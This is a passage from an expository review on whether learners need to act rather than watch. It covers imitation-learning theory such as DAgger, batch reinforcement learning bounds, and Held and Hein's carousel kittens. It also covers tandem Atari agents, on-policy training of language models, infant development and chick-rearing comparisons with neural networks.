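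The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner performs the task itself, while the expert says what it would have done in each situation the learner gets into. The learner adds these answers to its dataset, trains again on everything, and repeats. If a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that it brings about itself, the bound becomes

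$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to get away from the wall, $u$ is about 3, and a policy with the same error rate loses at most 0.3 of a step in the shorter corridor. DAgger finds a policy of this kind, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

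This works only if recovery is possible. If the robot were walking along a cliff edge, $u$ could be as large as $T$ and the quadratic penalty would return. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a 2020 proof that in the worst case the penalty remains even for a learner that can question the expert. DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout, and a learner flexible enough to do well in all the situations it collects.

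Ross and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, all in software. In a kart-racing game, a program trained to copy a human driver didn't improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the program trained by copying often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed how to get unstuck. DAgger put the learner in front of those obstacles until it learned to get past them. The third task was reading handwritten words letter by letter, using the previous guess as a clue. DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6% to 85.5%, probably because a wrong letter affects just a small part of the next input.

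The same problem affects a language model that learns to imitate a stronger one. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case error that grows with the square of the number of reasoning steps when the model trains only on its teacher's text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger in which the student writes an answer and the teacher corrects it token by token. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger itself to a program that searches for documents in several steps. A wrong passage stays in the query and misleads every later search, so the program trains on queries that already contain its own errors.

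### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a learner can often avoid the quadratic penalty without any practice. They analysed the usual way of training language models, which penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct action. Instead of counting errors per step, they asked how likely the copy is to depart from the expert anywhere in a whole run. A run with no departure earns exactly what the expert would have earned, and a run with one loses at most $R$, the largest total reward a run can bring. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, they prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

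$$\text{reward lost} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the task appears only through $R$. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 14,000 demonstrations keep the loss to about 1% of $R$, whether a run lasts a hundred steps or ten thousand. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, as it does for DAgger when recovery is easy.

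The bound assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the expert's policy is among the candidates. It stays independent of task length only if the number of candidates does not grow with that length, which usually means using the same network at every step, as most practical systems do. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on plain copying in this setting. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse.

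Interaction helps again if the learner is too small to reproduce the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) point out that an expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and a learner copying the expert must then memorise those choices. It can be much easier to learn how much future reward each action brings. But a learner that does this may take a different route from the expert's and reach situations the demonstrations don't cover. Viano and colleagues prove that querying the expert along the learner's own route solves this problem, and that in general no method limited to recorded demonstrations can do as well. In simulated control tasks, their method's advantage was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

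Continuous actions are another exception, which matters for robots. An imitator can reproduce a word or a button press exactly, but its joint torques will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances normally die out on their own. An error that grows by 10% at each step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any smooth, simple policy that imitates the expert accurately will destabilise one of the two.

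This result doesn't show that the learner itself has to practise. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common robotics techniques prevent the explosion of errors. One is to commit the policy to several actions at a time, which works if the system is stable when left alone. The other is to add random disturbances to the expert's movements while recording, so that the demonstrations include small recoveries. On a simulated running robot, enough added noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than added noise, partly because the learner's own attempts were too poor to be useful.

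The copy therefore lacks examples of recovery, and practising is only one way to get them. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) similarly advises engineers to check for several possible causes of failure, such as demonstrations that don't cover the situations a robot will meet, before blaming imitation itself. For a physical robot, though, a person usually has to produce the examples of recovery by guiding a real machine through them.

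### A dataset fixed in advance

The largest gap between acting and watching appears in reinforcement learning. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) compares a learner that works from a fixed dataset with an online learner that can use each result to decide what to try next.

Zanette assumes very favorable conditions for the learner with a fixed dataset. A helper who knows every problem the learner might face, but not which one it will face, chooses the best possible dataset of a given size. Each entry gives the exact reward and the exact probability of every outcome, as if someone had repeated the action infinitely often. The learner also knows that the value of an action under the best policy is a weighted sum of known features.

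In Zanette's problem, a learner can take a safe action worth 0.5 in total, which ends the game. Otherwise it picks a point in a $d$-dimensional space, within a distance of 1 from the origin and with no negative coordinates. In half of the possible worlds, a learner that keeps choosing one particular direction, $w$, earns $1 - \gamma$ at every step, for a total of 1 when rewards are discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. In the other half it earns nothing. Actions outside a small region around $w$ earn nothing in either kind of world, so the learner can find out which kind it is in only by acting inside that region.

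The online learner finds $w$ by trying actions elsewhere in the space, because the probability that the game continues after an action depends on how closely the action lines up with $w$. If the learner moves a distance $\gamma$ along one axis, that probability equals the corresponding coordinate of $w$. After $d$ such tests, one per axis, it knows $w$. It then tries $w$ once to see whether there is a reward, for a total of $d + 1$ actions.

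The other learner can work out $w$ too, if its dataset contains the same $d$ tests, but it cannot then try $w$. The helper chose the entries before anyone knew $w$, so to be sure of covering it, the dataset would have to include a point near every direction $w$ might have taken. For $\gamma = 0.99$, "near" means within about eight degrees. In 20 dimensions, Zanette's bound then comes to more than 70 billion entries, while the online learner needs 21. With a smaller dataset, for some $w$ the learner can do no better than toss a coin between $w$ and the safe action. Repeating the same measurements wouldn't help, since the results are already exact.

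This is an artificial worst case. All the decisive information is in one tiny region, and rewards elsewhere don't help locate it. In many practical tasks, a near miss is at least somewhat better than a wild one. Zanette notes that, under the same generous assumptions, the difficulty disappears for tasks with a fixed number of steps or with few enough situations and actions to list them all. Other researchers have identified further conditions under which a good fixed dataset is enough.

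The online learner could have planned its first $d$ tests in advance, since only its last action depends on what it found. An engineer who read the first dataset and ordered one more measurement would close the gap between 70 billion and 21. In this problem, the exponential advantage comes from one chance to request more data after seeing the first results, and the learner doesn't have to collect the data itself.

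### Interaction without a body

None of these theorems assumes a physical body. They define an action as a choice from some set, and the environment as whatever returns a result. The choice can be a motor command, a web search or a change to a line of code. A program that edits software and runs tests can pick the most informative input, change one setting while holding the others fixed, learn from its own errors, and return to a place that an earlier result pointed to. Any advantage the theorems establish for an agent that acts applies to this program as much as to a robot.

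The conditions may even be easier for the program to meet. It can often undo a mistake easily by restoring a saved copy, and it can run many experiments at once. The theorems count every trial equally, regardless of how long it takes or what damage it does, so they leave out much of what makes physical experience hard to gather.

They are also silent on bodily senses and helpful mechanics, whose effects one can measure only by comparing particular bodies on particular tasks.

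To learn about friction, a program still needs something that pushes real objects, or a simulator that somebody has already made accurate. But it doesn't need to do the pushing itself, because it could tell a person how hard to push each time and, in ten tries, find the force that moves the box.

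## Experiments that pair an acting learner with a watching one

Learning theorists can work out how much acting might help in the worst case, but not how much it helps an ordinary learner. Researchers can measure that by giving two learners the same experience and letting only one control it. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in 1963, and researchers at DeepMind and Google did it with game-playing programs in 2021. In both experiments, the learner that only watched did far worse. But in 2023 another team, mostly at Google DeepMind, had programs copy an expert's recorded experiments, and the programs then discovered causal links that were not in the recordings.

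### Kittens on a carousel

Held and Hein tested whether a kitten has to walk to learn to guide its movements by sight. They raised eight pairs of kittens in the dark until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at 8 to 12 weeks of age. Two more pairs had seen light earlier, but in holders that kept them from walking. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness. The other rode in a small box at the far end of a pivoting bar, and a linkage made the box follow the first kitten's movements. Since the stripes looked the same all the way round, the two kittens saw nearly the same thing.

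Held and Hein ran three main tests. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see if it stretched out its paws before touching down, and moved a hand towards its face to see if it blinked. In the third test, called the visual cliff, they set the kitten on a narrow bridge across a sheet of glass, with a solid surface just under the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other.

In the eight main pairs, the walking kittens began to stretch out their paws after 9 to 63 hours on the carousel, or about 30 on average. After the same number of hours, the carried kittens neither stretched out their paws nor blinked. On the visual cliff, the walking kittens stepped off on the shallow side twelve times out of twelve, while the carried kittens chose the deep side about half the time. Held and Hein concluded that to develop these responses, a kitten must see the world move as a result of its own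 movements.

After two days of running about freely in a lit room, the carried kittens passed the tests too. It is unclear whether watching had saved them any time. It may even have slowed them, since Hein and colleagues reported in 1970 that kittens with a history of being carried took longer to develop a similar paw response than kittens that had always walked.

Ten pairs is a small sample, but the walking kitten did better in every pair, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. A bigger worry is that the carried kittens may have differed from the walking ones in other ways. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues, who suspected that carried kittens paid less attention, gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to avoid the deep side of the cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their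 attention did not. The kittens that watched the cars had not walked, so walking can't be necessary for learning to see depth.

Attention is probably not the whole explanation either. In a 1970 study, Hein and colleagues had kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the paw and cliff tests when using the walking eye but failed both when using the riding eye. A kitten that was generally fearful or slow to learn would have failed with either eye, though it could still have paid less attention during the rides.

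The deficit also depends on which of its own movements an animal cannot see. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes kittens that grew up wearing a collar that kept them from watching their paws move independently. They stretched out their paws towards an approaching surface as usual but could not aim a reach. The visual cortex of a mouse normally responds strongly when what the animal sees doesn't match how it is moving. In mice raised from birth with no link between what they see and how they move, this response appears only after they first experience the normal link.

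Held's group found something similar in human adults wearing prisms that shifted their view sideways. People who walked around adapted to the prisms, but people who steered themselves in a wheelchair did not, even though they also chose where to go. If reliable, this result would mean that adaptation depends on the particular bodily movement and not only on choosing one's actions. But several other laboratories found that people could adapt without moving themselves, and by the late 1970s most psychologists in the field thought self-produced movement helped adaptation but was not essential.

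### Two game players, one set of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a software version of the carousel, which removes boredom and fear as factors. Their learners were neural networks that play Atari games. For each action $a$ in a situation $s$, the network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but makes a small fraction of its moves at random.

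In the *tandem* design, two networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights. Only one of them, the active agent, plays during training. A store holds its latest million moves, each recorded with the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. At every step, both networks train on the same small batch from this store, so they learn from the same records in the same order. Training lasts 200 million moves. After every million, each agent plays alone for 500,000 moves as a test, and neither learns from these moves.

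Ostrovski and colleagues found that, across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn from the same data that the active agent learned from. The size of the gap varied, and in easy games such as Pong the passive agent did fairly well. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of recorded situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent also greatly overestimated some values. Neither agent had a body, so touch and the mechanics of limbs could not have caused the gap.

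An example shows how identical data can produce such different players. Suppose that in some situation moving left is worth 10 points and moving right is worth 4, and the active agent nearly always moves left. Both agents learn that left is worth about 10. They have little data about moving right, so they extrapolate from other situations, and either might estimate its value at 12. If the active agent makes this mistake, it moves right, earns 4 points and corrects its estimate. If the passive agent makes it, the active agent keeps moving left, and the data never correct the error.

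Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes of the gap. The first was *bootstrapping*, in which a network uses its own estimates as training targets. After an action $a$ earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, the network moves its estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is a slightly older copy of the network. If a network overestimates the value of one action, the error can spread to its estimates for situations that lead to that action. To test how much this mattered, the researchers gave the passive network its partner's targets, so that both had the same inputs and targets at every step. The passive network stopped overestimating values, but its scores improved only a little, so bootstrapping worsened the problem but was not its main cause.

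Another possible cause was the data. The passive agent did much better relative to the active agent when the active agent made more random moves, which gave both networks more evidence about unusual actions. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous command instead of carrying out the new one, made little difference. A larger store of past moves helped somewhat but mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Extra training on the same data made it perform worse, so the problem was not simply too little training.

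The remaining possible cause was the way a neural network extrapolates. When the passive network used the first four of the active network's five layers and trained only the last one itself, it played about as well as the active network. In simpler control tasks, the gap between the two was smaller for wider networks and tended to be larger for deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that the main cause was the combination of too little data on actions the active agent rarely took and the network's poor extrapolation to those actions.

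In the *forked tandem* design, an agent first trains normally for part of the 200 million moves, and the researchers then copy it. The original stops learning but keeps playing, and the copy continues training on records of that play. The two networks are identical at the fork, so the copy starts out as a good player and learns from a player whose play initially matches its own. Yet in all but the easiest games, the copy's play soon collapsed. The same thing happened when the researchers removed bootstrapping and trained the copy to predict the total reward that actually followed each recorded move, even though its predictions for those moves became accurate.

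In the forked design, data from the learner's own earlier policy was not enough, because the copy lacked data about its current behaviour as it changed. In another experiment, both agents played and stored their data separately, and the passive agent trained on a mixture of the two. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared with an equal mixture.

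Ostrovski and colleagues infer that a learner generally needs at least a moderate amount of its own experience to learn to act. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these experiments, which used a learning method designed for agents that can try things out. As they acknowledge, earlier researchers got good results from fixed data by keeping all 200 million moves from an agent's training instead of only the latest million. Other methods discourage a learner from choosing actions that its data barely cover.

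### Learning to experiment from somebody else's experiments

A person can learn a good deal about doing science from a textbook that describes other people's experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program could learn in the same way and then run new experiments on something those experiments did not cover.

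The simplest task had five variables, A to E, which influenced one another in a different pattern in each episode. The agent first had five moves in which to experiment, and in each it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and observe the others. It was then given a variable to maximize and had to choose the best intervention. During training, the agent took no actions. It watched an expert program experiment on each variable and use the results to reach the goal, and it learned to imitate the expert by predicting its next action.

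During training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D had the strongest effect on E, so the agent had to discover this causal link from its own experiments. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations alone. This comparison was needed because a cruder rule, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E, could also have earned some of the reward.

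Agents that could only observe the variables before choosing did much worse than agents that could act on them during the test, though still better than agents that couldn't observe at all. Variety in the training data also mattered. The main training set covered 1,277 patterns of influence. An agent trained on 428 patterns could still handle new links to some extent, but one trained on 195 mostly couldn't.

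Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to choose experiments or just to repeat a fixed routine. They raised the number of variables to ten and marked five as relevant in each episode. The agent learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and ignore the rest, even for sets of five that had not appeared in training.

In a second task, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these dimensions, and had to work out which dimension counted. In three practice rounds it could use a "magic wand" to change a feature of an object, such as its colour, and then pick up an object to test whether being unique in that feature earned a reward. In the final round it had no wand, and each object was unique in a different way. The agent learned this task from recordings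 too, and could handle new combinations of features. It learned much better when it also had to predict short written explanations of what each experiment had shown.

The researchers then turned the odd-one-out task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had trained only on predicting text. The model's input contained four complete example games in which only two of the three dimensions, say colour and shape, ever earned a reward. In the test game, the third dimension, texture, earned the reward. Chinchilla usually solved the test game if the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not if they included neither. With both, it still performed far above the 25% expected from guessing when the researchers added an unexpected fourth object to the final round. The results depended on the quality of the examples, which the researchers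 selected by trying ten sets. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did drastically worse at games where texture was the answer.

These results show that a learner can learn how to experiment without acting during training. They provide little evidence about efficiency, because the imitating agents had an unlimited supply of expert episodes and never saw the same one twice. The systems were also small and orderly compared with the physical world. Lampinen and colleagues expect active learning to produce more robust strategies, and they cite the kitten and tandem experiments as evidence that it can be more effective.

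### What the watchers were missing

The three experiments disagree less than they seem to, because the learners received different kinds of data and had to learn different things.

| Watching learner | What its data contained | What it had to learn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried kittens (Held and Hein) | the changing view, without the walking kitten's commands to its legs | how its own movements and its view go together | failed the tests until it could walk freely |
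| Passive game players (Ostrovski and colleagues) | situations, actions and rewards | the value of every action, including rare ones | usually much worse than its partner |
| Imitating agents (Lampinen and colleagues) | situations, an expert's actions and their results | what the expert would do next | close to optimal, if it could experiment during the test |

*Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a carried kitten has no access to the walking kitten's motor commands, whereas recordings from a robot may contain both what it sensed and what it did. Such recordings are therefore a better source of data than what the carried kitten saw, so the kitten experiment is weak evidence against learning from them.

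The passive game players had difficulty because they had to learn values, not because their data lacked actions, since it included every one. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value needs to know that all the alternatives are worse, and a single overestimate can make it choose the wrong action. An agent that copies an expert only needs to know what the expert would do, though it can still drift into situations the expert never met. Lampinen and colleagues used short episodes, which left little time for this drift.

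One of Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They trained the passive network to reproduce its partner's estimates for all the actions in each situation, including those the partner did not take. The gap shrank greatly, and in some games it closed. The passive network still produced no data of its own, but it now had information about actions it would otherwise have had to guess about. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) is consistent with this explanation. It reproduced the gap and suggests that the learning method may not have been efficient enough to use the other agent's data.

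### How much of its own data a watcher needs

How the world responds to an action doesn't depend on who takes it, so learning a world model might seem to avoid the problem. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 tasks, mostly with simulated robots. The study used a later version of the method that taught a physical A1 robot to stand up and walk in *DayDreamer*. It compared an active agent with one watcher that saw the active agent's data in the original order and another that had the whole record from the start.

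Both watchers generally did worse. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the training data, compared with about 55 and 37 times for the two watchers' routes. These agents practise inside their world models, so a watcher can learn to exploit a mistake in its model. An active agent soon tries such a plan in the real environment and finds that it fails, but a watcher keeps practising it and, when tested, ends up in places that its model has little data on. In some tasks, the gap remained even when the watcher used exactly the same world model as the active agent, so an accurate model does not always help.

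The watchers needed broader data. They did worse when trained only on recordings of skilled behaviour, because these covered so few situations. They did much better with recordings from an agent that had deliberately explored places where its predictions were uncertain. A watcher that had all of these recordings from the start generally did better than the agent that had collected them, and one that saw them in the original order usually did about as well as that agent. In difficult tasks such as making a four-legged robot run, however, pure exploration produced too little relevant experience, and combining pursuit of the task with some exploration worked better.

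When the watchers collected 10% of their data themselves, they performed about as well as the active agent. A version that collected new data only when it strayed into unfamiliar situations needed less than 6% on average. If these figures carry over to physical robots, recordings could replace most, but not all, of a robot's own practice.

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) describes Atari experiments in which two agents shared all their data, and the agent that produced 10% of it still fell behind the one that produced the rest. This fits with Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that producing 10% to 20% of the data narrows the gap without closing it. The gap also causes problems for some game-playing systems that train ten networks together in the hope of exploring more widely, because each network learns mostly from games played by the others.

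### Language models trained on other models' answers

Engineers can similarly train a language model further on its own answers or on another model's. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared how much a model forgot with each method while it learned something new. When they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model an arithmetic game using correct answers from a larger model, its accuracy at the game rose by 25.5 percentage points, but its average accuracy on other tasks fell by 36.4. When they used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, its accuracy at the game rose by 60.4 points and its average accuracy on other tasks did not fall.

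The two methods differ in other ways besides who writes the answers, so the researchers varied other features of the training and found that the source of the data mattered most. Answers that the model itself wrote before training began did not prevent forgetting, but answers collected afresh at the start of each pass through the data largely did. Training on answers recorded during a reinforcement learning run also reduced forgetting, which suggests that recorded answers can provide some of the benefit if they come from a learner as it improves.

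Other purposes may require fresher data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on its own correct, reasonably brief answers to shorten its reasoning. The reasoning quickly became shorter and stayed accurate when the model wrote new answers at every step, but when it wrote a new batch only every 50 steps, the reasoning shortened only slightly and accuracy fell substantially. In *CroCo* (2026), learning from preferences between another model's answers in several languages improved a model by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, whereas training on the model's own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings.

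Models don't always learn best from their own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the small model Phi-2 learned more from other models' answers and got slightly worse when it trained on its own, while the stronger Llama-3 benefited more from its own. The proposed explanation is that a model must pick up the desired behaviour from outside before it can usefully refine it. A model that can't yet produce good answers has little to learn from choosing among its own attempts.

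*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (November 2026) used a paired design from animal research. In a classic experiment, pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could stop them. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape from shocks that they could have avoided. In the 2026 study, two identical copies of a language model received the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's answers determined the rewards. That copy then learned a new task faster, and the result held up in a larger model. The other copy differed from the passive game players because it gave its own answers and received rewards unrelated to them, whereas the game players' data recorded which action had earned each reward.

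## What children and newborn animals learn from, and machines given the same input

People who think learners need bodies often point to babies, who seem to learn a great deal from very little experience. Researchers can measure how much experience babies get, study what changes when they begin to move, and study what people still learn when they cannot move or see. More recently, researchers have given machines roughly the same input as a newborn chick or a small child.

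### How much practice a baby gets

Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012), in *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. At six hours a day, that would be about 14,000 steps and 100 falls daily, or more than 400,000 steps a month. The physical A1 robot, which is four-legged, walked after about 17 minutes of experience. The comparison is unfair to the infants, who balance on two legs, grow while they learn, and must handle rugs, stairs and toys, but the amount they practice still makes walking a poor example of babies learning from little data.

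New walkers covered more ground in less time than experienced crawlers and fell about as often, which may be why infants who crawl well start walking.

Babies' practice is varied as well as plentiful. For *Variety Wins*, researchers traced the paths 90 infants took around a playroom and used them to train simulated soccer-playing robots. Teams trained on the infants' wandering paths beat teams trained on straight lines, circles and squares. The robots benefited from variety that the infants had produced, so a learner does not always have to generate its own varied practice.

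Some of what babies learn applies only to one way of moving. Experienced crawlers slide safely down steep slopes. In experiments by the psychologist Karen Adolph, babies who had recently learned to walk started at the top of a steep slope on their hands and knees. About half the time they stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and an experimenter had to catch them. They seem to have learned how their bodies behave on a slope when crawling, and had to learn this again for walking.

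### What changes when a baby starts to crawl

In *Travel Broadens the Mind* (2000), the psychologist Joseph Campos and colleagues argued that crawling changes how babies perceive, search for hidden objects and respond to other people. Fear of heights is the most closely studied example. Mothers report that babies who have just begun to crawl will plunge off a bed or staircase, but that they start avoiding drops within two to four weeks (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, 2013).

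Laboratory tests show the same pattern. On the visual cliff, the glass-covered drop that Held and Hein also used with their kittens, new crawlers head straight across the deep side when their mothers call, but later they refuse. Being lowered towards the deep side at first slows a baby's heart, but after some weeks of crawling it makes the heart speed up instead.

Better depth perception does not explain the change. Babies who cannot yet crawl put out their arms when someone lowers them towards the shallow side but not the deep side, so they can already tell the two apart. Falls do not explain it either, since babies who have fallen more are at most slightly more wary.

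Anderson and colleagues favour an explanation based on visual proprioception, which is sensing one's own movement from how the scene flows past the eyes. Toddlers standing in a small room with movable walls will fall over when the walls slide, because their body corrects for a movement it has not made. As babies crawl, they come to rely on this flow for balance. At the edge of a drop the usual flow is missing, so the baby feels unsteady.

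In *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights*, researchers took babies who could not yet crawl and randomly assigned some of them to drive a small powered vehicle. These babies became more sensitive to visual flow and warier of heights than a control group. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to be due to the drivers being more mature.

The drivers did not have to coordinate their arms and legs as a crawler does, so the experience that mattered was probably moving through space under their own control. A third group, driven along the same routes by someone else, would help test this. Riding in arms and pushchairs had evidently not been enough to make babies wary of heights, but a passenger has little reason to watch where it is going. Crawling is not strictly necessary, since a few babies are wary of heights before they can crawl. A movable camera may still be no substitute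 for a body here, because on this account the fear comes from a feeling of losing one's balance.

The evidence for wider effects is weaker. Schwarzer, Freitag and Schum (2013), in *How Crawling and Manual Object Exploration are Related to the Mental Rotation*, showed 48 nine-month-olds a video of a rotating object, then the same object at new angles and its mirror image. The 24 babies who could crawl looked longer at the mirror image, which suggests they could tell it from the original. Among the others, the response depended on whether they readily handled toy blocks. The study compared babies who already crawled with babies who did not, so the crawlers may have been ahead in other ways.

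*Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants* comes closer to a causal test. After eight weeks of crawling training on a mini-skateboard, the trained babies scored higher on general development and communication. Parents provided the scores through a questionnaire, so their expectations may have contributed to the difference.

If movement helps communication, part of the reason may be social. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 50 infants in which those who could walk were more likely than crawlers to fetch distant objects, carry them and bring them to their mothers. A parent who is handed a shoe will probably talk about it, so the child's movement can change the language the child hears. Another learner could get some of that benefit from a recording of the conversation.

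### Growing up without moving or seeing normally

The few studies of children who have never moved normally suggest that moving is not necessary for learning language. In 1962 the linguist Eric Lenneberg described a boy who had never been able to speak but understood complicated spoken instructions. This single case is enough to show that a child can learn to understand a language without practising its sounds.

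Children with type II spinal muscular atrophy have very weak muscles from infancy and never walk unaided, but the disease largely spares their thinking. A French study of 12 such children, aged three and four, found that their language was ahead of their age. Perhaps adults talk to them more, or the children rely more on talking to get what they want.

The evidence on spatial learning is mixed. Campos and colleagues described a handful of infants with spina bifida, which often delays crawling. The infants got better at searching for hidden objects only once they began to move about, months later than usual. In a British study of a few dozen physically disabled teenagers, those who had never been very mobile were worse at finding shortcuts through a simulated maze than those who had lost mobility as they grew up. But about a dozen young children with spinal muscular atrophy, tested in France,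 were as good at searching for hidden toys as healthy children were.

Fluid on the brain, which often accompanies spina bifida, can itself impair spatial thinking and may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, and the groups were so small that a few unusual children could change the result. At most, the studies support the claim that moving oneself helps with some spatial skills.

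Blindness removes a sense and also delays movement. The psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg followed ten blind babies in the 1970s and found that they crawled and walked late, even though their posture and strength developed on time. They could not see a distant toy to move toward, and they took most of a year to start reaching for things they could only hear.

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied three blind children, one of them in detail, for *Language and Experience* (1985). The children's first words came somewhat late, but by about the age of three their language was close to normal. One girl had worked out her own meaning for "look". She raised her hands when told to "look up", whereas blindfolded sighted children raised their faces. She tapped a table when told she could touch it but not look at it, and felt it all over when told she could look. She also understood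 that sighted people could see things from a distance.

Adults blind from birth know a lot about vision. In studies by the neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind people distinguished "peek" from "stare" and "sparkle" from "glow" much as sighted people did. They knew that two stop signs are more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and could explain why. They agreed less with sighted people about the colours of particular animals. In earlier work by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, blind people often knew the colours of fruits and vegetables but, unlike sighted people, made little use of colour when judging which ones were alike. Most of these studies tested about twenty blind people or fewer.

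These findings count against the view that a word has no meaning for someone who lacks the matching sensory experience, but they do not show what a learner with no body could do. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a woman born blind with cerebral palsy who had never used her hands but was eloquent and well informed because people had read to her all her life. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum took her case as evidence that a program could acquire common sense without a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that she still had a body, that other people moved her around, and that she had physical feelings.

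### Chicks that had seen only one object

With machines, researchers can take away much more. They can also match a machine's input to an animal's, if they control everything the animal has seen. Chicks are suitable for this because they can walk on their first day.

In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in the dark and raised each one alone between two screens. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks *imprint* on an object they see early in life, becoming attached to it and staying near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar object from the angle the chick was used to, so on most trials the unfamiliar object was the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen. The chicks still spent more time with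 their own object on 69% of the trials that showed it from a new angle, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a virtual copy of the chamber and moved a camera through it at random. For each of the four combinations of object and viewing angle, they trained networks on 10,000 images from the camera. The best methods, which needed no labels, altered each image slightly, for instance by cropping it, and trained the network to give the altered versions similar internal descriptions. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to use these descriptions to tell the two objects apart. The networks did about as well as the chicks on new views, even when the classifier was trained on views of each object from only one range of angles.

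Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, repeated the test with transformers, a type of network that has fewer built-in assumptions about how images are organised and is reputed to need more data. The transformers trained on 80,000 images per condition and learned to give similar descriptions to views less than a third of a second apart. They also matched the chicks, and larger transformers did not need more images than smaller ones.

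The networks needed far fewer distinct views than the chicks but processed more images in total. Both studies assume, for a rough comparison, that a visual system learns from about ten images a second. At that rate, the 10,000 images given to Lee and colleagues' networks equal 17 minutes of looking, and the 80,000 given to Pandey and colleagues' transformers equal a little over two hours. The chicks had a week. But Lee and colleagues' networks went through their images 500 times, for a total of 5 million presentations, and Pandey and colleagues' transformers went through theirs 100 times, for 8 million. A chick that is awake half the time would take in about 3 million images in a week.

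The networks also had an advantage in the test because their classifiers trained on labelled pictures of both objects. A chick first saw the unfamiliar object during testing, and nobody told it which object to approach. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that used no labels, the system still scored above chance.

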